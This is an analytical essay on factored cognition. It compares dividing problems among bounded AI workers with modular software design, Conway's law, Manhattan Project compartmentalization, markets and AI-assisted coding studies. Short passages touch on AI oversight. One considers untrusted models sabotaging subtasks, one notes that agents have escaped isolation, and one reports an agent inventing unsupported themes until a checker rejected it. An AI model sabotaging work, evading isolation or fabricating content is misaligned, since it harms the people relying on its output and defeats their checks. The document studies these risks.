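A rough overview can also help. Dosi, Faillo and Marengo (2006), in *Toward Formal Representations of Search Processes and Routines in Organizational Problem Solving*, describe a model by Gavetti and Levinthal in which an organization first consults a simplified map. The map covers only some of the parts and gives the average payoff for each of their possible states. The organization picks the most promising state and then adjusts the remaining parts one at a time. In the two-part example, a map of the first part would show an average payoff of 0.5 if that part is in state 0 and an average of 1 if it is in state 1. The organization would choose state 1, and a worker who then adjusted the second part would reach the configuration 11. In the simulations,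 organizations that combined a map with local search came to dominate those that used only one.

This is encouraging for factored cognition, since a worker with 15 minutes can read a rough map. But in the model, the correct averages are given. In a real problem, somebody has to draw the map, and it won't include the detour if nobody has thought of it.

Another remedy is for workers to send up several options instead of one answer. In a model by Rivkin and Siggelkow, which Dosi and colleagues also describe, departments send proposals to a chief executive, who picks the best combination. If each department sends only its favourite, the executive has nothing to choose from. If both workers in the two-part example sent up both states of their part, the executive could compare four combinations and would find 11. Ten departments with two options each would produce 1,024 combinations, and twenty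 would produce over a million. An executive with 15 minutes could therefore use this method only for a handful of closely linked parts.

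## Defining modules and interfaces

Marengo and Dosi's workers had to take the links between parts as given. People who design something new can often weaken those links, and so make the design more nearly decomposable, by choosing what the people working on one part need to know about the others. Programmers have thought a lot about this, because a large program needs many people to write it but has to run as a single program. They divide it into modules and write an interface for each, which describes what the module provides to the others. If the interface is good, it is all that people working on other modules need to know about that module.

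### One program, divided by step or by decision

The computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing the same small program. As Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, describes it, the program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes an index in which readers can look up a line by any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end and then sorts all the results alphabetically. *Pride and Prejudice* would get three entries:

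- and Prejudice Pride
- Prejudice Pride and
- Pride and Prejudice

Parnas thought most programmers would make each step a module. One module reads the lines, one shifts the words, one sorts the results, one prints them, and a fifth runs the others in order. These modules share tables in the computer's memory, so everyone writing them has to know the tables' exact layout, including how many characters fit into each memory cell.

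Parnas's alternative gives each important design decision its own module. Only whoever writes a new storage module needs to know how the text is stored in memory. The other modules request characters by position, such as the third character of the second word of line 5. Similarly, only whoever writes the shifting module needs to know whether the program stores the shifted lines or computes them on demand.

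Parnas then listed five changes that someone might want to make later. These are the modules that programmers would have to rewrite for each:

| Change | Divided by step | Divided by decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a different input format | Reading | Reading |
| Stop keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Storage |
| Pack the characters differently | Every module | Storage |
| Store the shifted lines themselves instead of a list of where they start | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
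| Sort entries as needed instead of all at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

Parnas called his criterion information hiding. The designer first lists the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, then confines each to one module. Each module's interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

The two finished programs could be identical when they run, differing only in what each programmer has to know while writing or changing them. Two decomposition trees could likewise contain the same calculations and reach the same answer, while one requires each worker to have far more context. The bus example followed the steps of a calculation, much like the program most programmers would write. Giving all of line B to one worker would have hidden the choice of route inside a single task.

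Parnas warned that his version, which used information hiding, could run much more slowly because its modules call one another all the time. He proposed a tool that would merge the modules' code before the program runs. In a tree of workers, each of those calls would be a question that one worker has to write and another has to answer.

The example explains the idea well but is weak evidence that it works at scale. Parnas himself says that a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and his main evidence that the method works is its use in student projects. Even on this small problem, he got an interface wrong and noticed only in hindsight. The interface specified an order for the shifted lines that nobody needed, which ruled out a version that produces them in alphabetical order from the start. The list of decisions likely to change also has to come from someone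 who has a good idea of the whole program and of what its users may want next.

### Fewer conversations

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and of their operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he explained why adding people speeds up a software project less than managers expect. If each of n people has to coordinate with each of the others, the number of pairs is

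n(n − 1)/2

Ten people form 45 pairs, and fifty people form 1,225. New people also have to learn about the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law.

Interfaces reduce the number of pairs of people who need to talk. Suppose the fifty people form ten teams of five. Each team has 10 pairs of members, so there are 100 pairs inside teams. If one person speaks for each team, there are another 45 pairs between teams, or 145 in total. If each team uses the work of only two others, at most 20 of those 45 pairs need to talk.

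But designers can't keep improving a system by cutting it into more modules. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, presents the British bank Monzo as a cautionary case. Its software consists of over 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies between them, even though fewer than 1% of all possible pairs depend on each other. Jackson distinguishes two mistakes. Fragmentation spreads one function over several modules, whose programmers then have to coordinate, and conflation puts several functions into one module, which makes it harder to write and to reuse. In a restaurant's booking program, for example, fragmentation occurs if the reservation module searches for free tables and marks them as taken, because its programmer then depends on how the table module works.

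In Ought's thought experiment, the person with 100 helpers has only 100 channels to manage, because the helpers never talk among themselves. If all 101 people talked to one another, there would be 5,050 channels. The arrangement therefore largely escapes Brooks's law, but one person has to specify 100 interfaces in 15 minutes, and no helper can ask another what a number means.

### Designs that resemble the organization

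Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, had already counted communication paths in *How do committees invent* (1968). He thought that two people working for a year would produce a better design than a hundred people working for a week, at about the same cost. He based this on experience, not measurement, but it is a reason to be careful with the figure of 25 hours for Ought's first layer of helpers. That figure is a sum of 15-minute slices, which treats them as interchangeable with 25 hours of one person's work.

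The article is famous for the claim that organizations can only produce designs that copy their own communication structure. Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints the argument, which starts from the premise that every part of a system has a group that designed it. If two parts work together, their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface, whereas the designers of unconnected parts had nothing to agree on. A diagram of the system's connections will therefore look like a diagram of who talked to whom. Conway's examples include a research organization that assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code for the computer) for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

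Workers in a decomposition tree communicate only with the workers directly above and below them. If Conway is right, two branches can affect each other only in ways that a worker above both has arranged.

Conway also described a turning point in large projects, when the first designer can barely understand the design anymore. The designer can either simplify it until it is understandable or delegate parts of it and lose control of the design. Managers with a budget and a deadline push for delegation. A bounded-context worker reaches this point within minutes on every hard question and rarely has time to do anything but delegate.

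Conway later recalled that Harvard Business Review rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis. Researchers have since tested whether people who work on interdependent parts also tend to talk, share an office or work for the same firm, a version of the thesis known as the mirroring hypothesis. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of those that looked for this correlation in firms and industries, 70% found strong evidence for it, 22% partial evidence and 8% none.

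The correlation is what Conway's argument predicts, but managers who group people according to a finished design would produce it too. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, provide somewhat more specific support. They found that more dispersed teams tend to write more modular software, as one would expect if people who rarely talk avoid making their parts depend on each other. (Dispersed teams may also choose projects that are easy to divide.)

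Colfer and Baldwin discuss an exception found in research on firms that assemble complex products from other companies' components. The components and most of the tasks were modular, but the assembling firms needed far more technical knowledge than they used in their own production. In the words of one study, such firms "know more than they make". Leo, in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, found that systems integrators mirror less when their customers demand more performance and reliability. Apparently the interfaces used for ordinary products are not always adequate for more demanding ones.

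### Somebody has to write the rules

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, is probably the best-known success of modular design. It was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs and use the same disk drives and printers. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark studied it in *Design Rules* (2000), and Colfer and Baldwin call it the first modular computer system. Specialized firms could later enter the market with a single module, because a module that followed IBM's rules would work with the rest. An engineer designing a disk drive for these computers needed to know a lot about disk drives but little about the inside of the processor.

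Design rules are decisions that everyone on a project has to follow, about what the modules are, how they connect and how to test them. Baldwin and Clark's account of how people arrive at such rules has a definite order:

1. Designers find out which parts depend on each other, and why.
2. They decide which of these dependencies to remove.
3. They write rules that remove them, and from then on most people can ignore the other modules.

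So information hiding comes after somebody has learned what to hide. Colfer and Baldwin call this process "lengthy and arduous", and warn that designers who divide a system too early will miss dependencies that can make the whole system fail. System/360 is therefore good evidence that people can build a part without understanding the others, but it provides little evidence about whether people who each see only a part could have written the rules. A tree would need many workers to reconstruct that understanding from short messages, or would have to start with rules from somewhere else.

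NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter shows that even a written interface can fail. A contractor's software calculated how hard the spacecraft's thrusters had pushed, and the navigators used the results to predict its path. The interface document specified metric units, newton-seconds, but the contractor's software gave the results in pound-force seconds. The navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds, so it underestimated each push by a factor of about 4.45. The errors added up during the flight, and in September 1999 NASA lost the spacecraft when it came too close to Mars.

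Softpanorama lists this as a real-life example of Conway's law, but it doesn't fit well. Conway reasoned that if two parts work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface. Here the designers had an agreement, and the two programs exchanged files for months with no obvious sign of a problem. Edward Weiler, then NASA's associate administrator for space science, said that people sometimes make errors and that the real problem was that NASA's checks failed to detect this one.

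Catching the error required a check that covered both sides of the interface. Someone who repeated the contractor's arithmetic in pounds would have found it correct, and so would someone who repeated the navigators' arithmetic with the numbers from the file. In a decomposition tree, "22.5" could pass every check that only repeats the arithmetic on its way up. A rule that every answer must state its unit would prevent this mistake. In general, though, the person who writes the interface has to guess which assumptions the other side doesn't share, which is hard without knowing something about how the other side works.

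### Does open source manage without a center?

Open-source software looks like a counterexample to much of this. Volunteers who have never met write programs that millions of people rely on, and no manager assigns the work. The programmer Eric Raymond argued for this way of working in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough testers and developers, someone will quickly find almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it.

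Finding a bug is a disjunctive task in Steiner's sense, since only one person has to succeed, so it is unsurprising that large numbers of people help. Designing a program is different, and Raymond did not claim that large numbers help with it. He thought a crowd could test, debug and improve a program but would find it very hard to start one.

In 2002, Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb studied who did what in two large projects. Hundreds of people had contributed code to the Apache web server, but the 15 most active had written more than four-fifths of the new code. Many more people fixed defects, and thousands reported problems. The most widely shared tasks were those that needed the least knowledge of the rest of the program. Mozilla, the web browser project that grew out of Netscape, had larger core groups and relied more on formal arrangements such as module owners and code inspections.

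In 2006, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared the structure of Mozilla's code with that of the Linux operating system. As Conway would have predicted, Linux, which scattered volunteers had developed, was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, which came out of a single company. Mozilla's developers then deliberately redesigned it to be more modular, and afterwards it was more modular than a comparable version of Linux.

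Open-source contributors also know far more about the rest of the project than workers in a tree would. Colfer and Baldwin found that 56% of the studies that tested the mirroring hypothesis in open collaborative projects, mostly software, did not support it. Contributors without the usual organizational ties often worked on parts that depended on each other. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to new ways of coordinating that digital technology makes possible. Anyone who wants to change a module of an open-source program can read all the others, run the whole program and look up old discussions. Although open source is a good example of coordination without managers, it is therefore a poor example of work by people who see only one piece.

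Somebody also has to decide which contributions go in. In Linux, maintainers look after different areas of the code and pass changes upwards, and Linus Torvalds, who started the project, makes the final decision on what goes into the main version. Such an integrator needs years of experience with the program but doesn't have to read every line. AI tools may be adding to integrators' workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the extra code from AI-assisted programming concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

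### Plenty of code, few reviewers

AI tools offer a partial test of what happens when the pieces become easy to produce. In one of Jackson's trials, a language model had to build a standard test application, a website where users post articles, tag them and mark favourites. Jackson's method divides such an application into independent functions and coordinates them only through separate short rules. The model specified and wrote all the functions in one attempt, but needed several rounds to get the rules right. Jackson's explanation is that functions such as posting or logging in are familiar from many other programs, while the rules that connect them are specific to this one.

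A much larger study found a similar imbalance among people who use AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes into the project, and a release is a version for users. The increases after about half a year were:

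| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents that work on their own | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not reported |

Demirer and colleagues summarize this as a cumulative increase of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Comparing commits with releases is slightly unfair, because agents that work on their own can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still several times the increase in releases.

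Part of the decline from left to right may only reflect that AI tools write wordier code, but this would affect lines of code much more than commits or pull requests. Demirer and colleagues explain the rest with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, for example to review changes. They chose the model's values to fit the results for autocomplete. In the standard form of such a model, with human effort unchanged, a stage that receives c times as much input then produces

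1 / ∛(0.75/c³ + 0.25)

times as much output. Three times the input gives 53% more output, and even unlimited input gives only 59% more. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and the limit would rise if AI took over more of the human effort. This may already be happening. Agents that work on their own raised pull requests by more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

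The study infers a human bottleneck from the pattern of output and did not measure how busy the reviewers were. He and colleagues did measure this, at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Some of this increase may have causes other than AI, since developers chose when and how much to use it.

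The company had more developers by then too, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5-fold, and each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
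| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests got human approval without any comment, both before and after. This company may be an extreme case, because it placed no limits on its developers' use of AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in a larger collection, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter, humans kept reviewing about 80% of those without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code for both kinds of pull request.

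At the company that He and colleagues studied, less human review caused no visible damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is mildly encouraging for factored cognition, since reviewers who approve a change without comment are probably using less context than those who discuss it. But these measures mostly detect mistakes that people notice soon. If an author lets a decision about data storage spread into every module, as in the program that Parnas divided by step, the problem can stay hidden until someone wants to change that decision. He and colleagues say that their measures can miss problems of this kind, and their data end ten months after the announcement.

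## Deciding what each member is told

In most organizations, people learn much more about the rest of a project from meetings, colleagues and old documents than they would from an interface. Secret projects try to prevent this, which makes them the closest human case to factored cognition.

### Need-to-know in the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States. Its head, General Leslie Groves, wanted all members to understand their own part thoroughly and nothing beyond it. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) quotes this rule from his memoir. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about the whole project. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's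 permission.

Many of them worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where large plants separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them didn't even know they were separating uranium.

Groves believed his rule also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. Kenneth Nichols, who oversaw Oak Ridge for the Army, later described a contest that supports this, in which young local women without scientific training got more out of the separation machines than physicists did. The women followed their instructions, while the physicists kept investigating why a needle on a dial had moved.

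At Los Alamos, by contrast, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, scientists rebelled against compartmentalization, and the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks where they could exchange ideas. The parts of the design affected one another a lot. In the summer of 1944, for example, measurements by Emilio Segrè's group showed that one of the two planned bombs, which fired pieces of plutonium together like a gun, would go off too early. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the laboratory then had to concentrate on implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives from all sides.

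The Manhattan Project is good evidence that thousands of people can do their parts without knowing the purpose, at least when better-informed people have designed the procedures. It is much weaker evidence that the design work can be done the same way. Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*), but it was the component for which he had to relax his rule limiting what people were told.

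### Green water at Oak Ridge

Feynman recalled a case in which the rule nearly caused a disaster. Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in a sample, and Oak Ridge kept getting it wrong. Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army at first refused, because it wanted to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place. When he finally walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. They told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

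The Army had thought about this. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and the plant would never hold that much in purified form. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a solution needs far less uranium to start a chain reaction. Feynman first said less than a tenth as much, then corrected himself to a hundredth. By modern values, a bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms and a solution surrounded by water needs a little under one, so the actual ratio is between his two figures. A chain reaction in such a solution wouldn't destroy a city, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

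When Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger, he found it was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room, but there were many more on the other side of the same wall. Someone who inspected each room separately could have judged both safe.

This was a hidden profile, like the refuge problem with the bridge and the dam. The physicists knew what water does to neutrons and the plant's staff knew how the uranium was stored, but neither group knew both. Segrè discovered the danger only because he had come to the plant for another reason.

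The remedy was to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and to keep the boxes apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that the staff couldn't follow the rules unless they understood how it all worked, and after thinking for five minutes the colonel agreed. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plants.

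No plant received only the rules, so we can't tell whether Feynman was right about them. He also told the story from memory, about thirty years later, for entertainment. But he had a good argument. A rule covers the situations its author foresaw, and someone who has only been told to space out the boxes in a room may not think about the room next door.

The missing knowledge fit into one lecture, and a worker with 15 minutes could have read most of it, which is encouraging for factored cognition. But someone first had to realize that the plant's staff needed it.

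### Telling the computing group what the numbers meant

In Feynman's other, more famous case, a group at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how an implosion would unfold. The operators were mostly young soldiers with some technical background, who punched and sorted numbers without knowing what they stood for. Feynman recalled that they had completed three problems in nine months before he took over. He got permission to tell them what the work was for, and they then completed nine problems in three months. They invented better methods and worked at night without supervision.

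Historians' figures show a smaller improvement. Lewis counts eight completed problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, says the group completed less than one problem a month at first, none in March 1945, and then 12 from April to July. The group therefore became three or four times faster, whereas Feynman's figures imply nine times.

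That is still a lot, but several other things changed at around the same time:

- In late 1944 IBM delivered better multiplying machines, two of which could also divide. Operators previously had to look up a reciprocal in a deck of cards and multiply by it.
- In January 1945 Feynman took over from Stanley Frankel, who had become so fascinated by the machines that he neglected supervision.
- The mathematician Richard Hamming joined in April 1945 to help with programming.
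- Operators began to run two or three problems at once, with a different colour of card for each, so that fewer machines stood idle.
- The first bomb test, in July 1945, was approaching.

The new machines alone can't explain the improvement, because the group had used them since November and still completed nothing in March. Archer attributes a major part of the improvement to running several problems at once. Lewis says that the operators came up with this idea after they learned the purpose. If so, the lecture may have helped them. But a well-informed manager could have had the same idea, and operators who knew nothing about bombs could have sorted cards by colour.

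Running several problems together also didn't make any single problem finish sooner. Near the end of the war, Los Alamos needed one result within about a month, which Feynman considered impossible. The operators managed it after noticing that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and then their neighbours. When they found a mistake, they recalculated about ten cards around it while the full deck of about 50 kept running, and later put the corrected cards back. People who knew only how to feed one machine would have found it hard to invent this method, because it depends on how mistakes spread through the whole calculation.

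Los Alamos never told its other computing group, about 25 people with desk calculators, what their work was for. In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, members of this group tested the implosion procedure. Each performed one kind of operation and passed the result on, and together they were as fast as the designers expected the machines to be. They apparently didn't need to know the purpose to do this kind of work.

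Enthusiasm probably explains some of the soldiers' improvement. Feynman remembered them exclaiming that they were fighting a war. That effect may not carry over to AI workers, which don't get bored with unexplained numbers the way young soldiers do. But workers who know what a number means can also notice when it looks wrong and may see a better way to calculate it, and this benefit could carry over.

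### Facts in separate agencies

Leaving people uninformed is riskier when their job is to discover a problem that nobody has described yet. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that separate US agencies and offices had held facts that might have exposed part of the plot behind the attacks. The CIA knew in early 2000 that one future hijacker had a US visa, and learned in March that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't have the two men added to the government's watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. FBI agents in Minneapolis hadn't seen that warning when they arrested a suspicious flight student in August.

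The Commission criticized need-to-know for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and it recommended that agencies share much more by default. Hindsight makes the relevant facts stand out from the thousands of other reports the agencies received, and a lack of clear responsibility also contributed to the failure. But a decomposition tree makes the same assumption as need-to-know, because whoever writes a subtask has to decide what the worker will need before anyone has started on it.

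Groves argued, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), that intelligence services learn a great deal by piecing together published scraps of information. This is a good reply, because if people can easily combine facts to find a danger, an enemy can combine them too. Openness at Los Alamos helped Soviet spying. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a friend who once lent Feynman his car, was using that car to carry secrets out to the Soviet Union. A spy at Oak Ridge who knew only what the dials should read could have revealed much less.

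This argument matters for AI if some of the workers might be untrustworthy. A model that doesn't know what its subtask is for would find it harder to sabotage the result in a targeted way. But a model without that knowledge is also less likely to notice when someone else has sabotaged the result.

### Checkers who see less on purpose

Withholding information can also make a check more reliable. In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, because a doctor who knew might see improvement where there was none. Some physicists hide their results from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. That rises to 10% if the second checker sees the first one's approval and trusts it.

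Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built such a separation into a group of language models that writes documents. Three of its seven agents do most of the work:

- The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources.
- The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support.
- The Critic sees the draft and the assignment, but not the sources, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

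The Composer revises its draft until the Corroborator accepts it and the Critic gives it a score of about 85. The Critic can't look at the sources because it lacks the software function that retrieves them. Waites's reason is that a reviewer who knows good evidence exists may not notice that the draft doesn't present it. AI agents have got around isolation elsewhere, so such barriers need testing.

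Waites ran the system on 474 small writing projects in early 2026, using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. It completed 69% of them, at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last.

We can't tell from this whether the separation helped. Waites did not try the same projects with a single agent, or with a Critic that could read the sources, and says that such comparisons are still needed. The quality scores come from the Critic, and the system kept revising drafts to raise them, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Waites also takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator was really discriminating, but a coin would produce the same split. (The system itself wrote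 most of the paper, under his direction.)

One case does illustrate what the two checkers are for. The Composer had to summarize the themes of a literature review, but its only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and short snippets. It first invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. Later it listed the entries, which was accurate but useless, and the Critic gave this 28 points. The Composer then refused to invent anything and suggested four other ways to proceed, which got 85 points. Waites says nobody instructed the system to behave like this, but the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

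The Corroborator could be wrong because of what it didn't see. It rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, partly because they described things the system could do that its documentation didn't mention. It could compare a claim with the documents, but it couldn't check how the system worked.

### Doing the work and noticing that it is wrong

In most of these cases, a worker needed much less context to do a piece of the work than to notice that something was wrong with it. Someone can move a container of uranium solution after a minute's instruction, but has to know about neutrons to see the danger. In the bus example, if someone mistypes the 10 minutes between line A's buses as 1, the worker who counts the buses will do the division correctly and answer 60 instead of 6. A worker who knows the question is about a small town's bus line will probably object.

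A sentence about the purpose of a subtask is therefore often worth adding. It wouldn't reveal the detour on line B, but a tree that gave every worker enough context to find it would no longer divide the problem.

It is less clear that workers should also know what answer to expect. A worker who knows the town expects six buses may stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get six. It would be safer for one worker to calculate the number and for another, who knows the expected range, to check it.

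Someone with very little context can sometimes ask the right question. A few months after his first visit, Feynman returned to Oak Ridge to look at the plans for a new plant, which was meant to stay safe if any single valve got stuck. He couldn't read the blueprints and didn't know whether a certain symbol was a valve or a window. He pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting to be told it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and found that a stuck valve there would be a problem. Feynman called it luck, but a hundred people who couldn't read blueprints could have asked the same question about every valve in the plant. They would still have needed engineers who could follow the pipes from floor to floor to answer it.

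## Moving information through prices and hierarchies

A need-to-know rule requires someone to decide in advance what each worker should learn. In a market nobody makes that decision, yet firms adjust to distant events they have never heard of. Economists have studied how much information people need for this, and how a chain of managers can condense a large amount of information for one decision. Their results matter for factored cognition because a worker in a decomposition tree also learns about the other branches only through short messages.

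### What a tin buyer doesn't need to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) imagined that tin had become scarcer, either because someone had found a new use for it or because a source of supply had disappeared. The price of tin rises, so a can maker uses less of it or replaces some with aluminium. That raises the price of aluminium, whose other users look for substitutes, and so on. Perhaps a handful of people know the original cause. Tens of thousands of others save tin without being ordered to and without needing to know which of the two causes was the real one.

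The can maker does need to know a lot about cans. Hayek's examples of such local knowledge include an underused machine, a worker with a neglected skill, and a cargo ship that would otherwise sail half empty. He argued that this knowledge can't reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a decision. So he wanted to leave the decision to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy.

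The tin buyers together solve a problem that none of them understands as a whole, but each knows one part of it very well, like the engineer who spent twenty years on aircraft wings. Someone who took over the can factory for 15 minutes would see the same price but not know which cans would still work with a thinner coating. Nobody has to combine the results, because each firm adjusts its own purchases and no one at the top needs an answer, unlike the town choosing between its two bus lines.

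### Information and incentive

A higher tin price is a sign to the can maker that tin is scarcer, and it also makes wasting tin expensive. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* uses this distinction between information and incentives to separate Hayek from his mentor Ludwig von Mises. Mises had stressed that people under socialism would lack incentives. Hayek went further and argued that planners would lack the necessary information even if incentives were no problem.

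Suppose everyone sincerely wants tin to go where it is most useful, but tin has no price. A can maker would gladly save some, but wouldn't know whether saving a kilogram was worth an extra hour of labour. Similarly, AI workers with no aim except the task might need no incentive to save tin, but they would still have to find out how scarce it is.

Some findings about organizations depend on incentives and may not apply to workers who have no interests of their own. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a firm in which each division has a self-interested manager who knows things the others don't. As the need to coordinate grows, the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to the divisions can be best even when coordination is extremely important. If the managers had no interests of their own, they would have no reason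 to mislead headquarters, and this argument for leaving decisions to them would no longer hold.

### How few numbers are enough

Prices are an efficient way to communicate in a certain class of economies. Hayek did not prove this, but the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter later did, as *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) explains. An announcer could propose a price for each good and a trade for each person. Each person would then check privately whether their trade is the best they could afford at those prices, so nobody would have to describe their preferences. If everyone accepts, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would benefit anyone without harming someone else.

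With n people and L goods, the announcement requires

n(L − 1)

numbers. One good can serve as money, so there are L − 1 prices. Each person's trade takes another L − 1 numbers, because the budget determines the last quantity, and the last person's trade is whatever the others leave. For 1,000 people and 50 goods this comes to 49,000 numbers, and each person has to look at only 98 of them. A full description of people's wishes could require vastly more, because each person may value every possible combination of quantities differently.

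Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that no method of a certain kind can establish efficiency with fewer numbers than the market uses. James Jordan added that the market is the only such method that uses this minimum and leaves everyone at least as well off as before trading.

As Segal (2006) notes, the results assume convex preferences, which roughly means that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. They also apply only to methods in which a small change in a message makes a small difference to its meaning. Without this restriction, a sender could combine two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.29 and 0.99 become 0.2999. A tiny transmission error could then change 0.2999 to 0.3000, which stands for 0.30 and 0.00, turning the second number from 0.99 into zero.

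Finally, the results are about checking a proposal. They don't explain how the announcer finds the right prices, which may take many rounds of adjustment.

### When every combination needs its own price

Setting one price per good stops working when goods come in whole units and affect each other's value. Suppose a town is selling two neighbouring plots of land. A school needs both and would pay 3 million for the pair, but nothing for one alone. A shop needs only one and would pay 2 million for either. The best outcome is for the school to get both plots, because it values the land most. But the shop will go without only if each plot costs at least 2 million. The pair would then cost at least 4 million, which is more than the school would pay, so no pair of prices leads to the best outcome.

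A separate price for the pair solves this. If the town asks 2.5 million for either plot alone and also 2.5 million for both together, the school buys both and the shop buys nothing. With two plots there are three bundles that may need a price, namely each plot and the pair. With L items there are

2ᴸ − 1

bundles, which is 1,023 for ten items, 1,048,575 for twenty and over a billion for thirty.

Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. In the worst case, these include a price for every bundle. Segal presents this as a formal version of Hayek's insight, but it also shows that a few prices are not always enough. The result does not depend on selfishness, since it holds even if all bidders report their wishes truthfully.

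Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one does not always reduce the amount of communication needed. With two bidders, a seller can secure at least half of the maximum value by selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder. To guarantee any larger share of the value of 40 items, the bidders might have to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take an average typist 164 years to type.

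This is a worst case, and they warn against concluding that real auctions are useless. For some kinds of preferences a few numbers do suffice:

- If bidders see the items as substitutes, one price per item is enough. A higher price for one item then never makes a bidder want another item less, as a higher price for one plot would for the school.
- If each item is worth less to a bidder who already has others, the best allocation can still require an enormous amount of communication. But the seller can offer the items one by one and give each to whoever gains most from it. This secures at least half of the maximum value, and two bidders for 40 items have to state only 80 numbers.
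- If the items are identical, bidders may need one number for each possible quantity to find the best allocation, but far less to come close to it.

The plots have the same structure as the two-part problem in which neither worker could improve anything alone. If the branches of a decomposition tree interact this way, the worker above them may need a number for every combination, and adding helpers doesn't shorten the messages.

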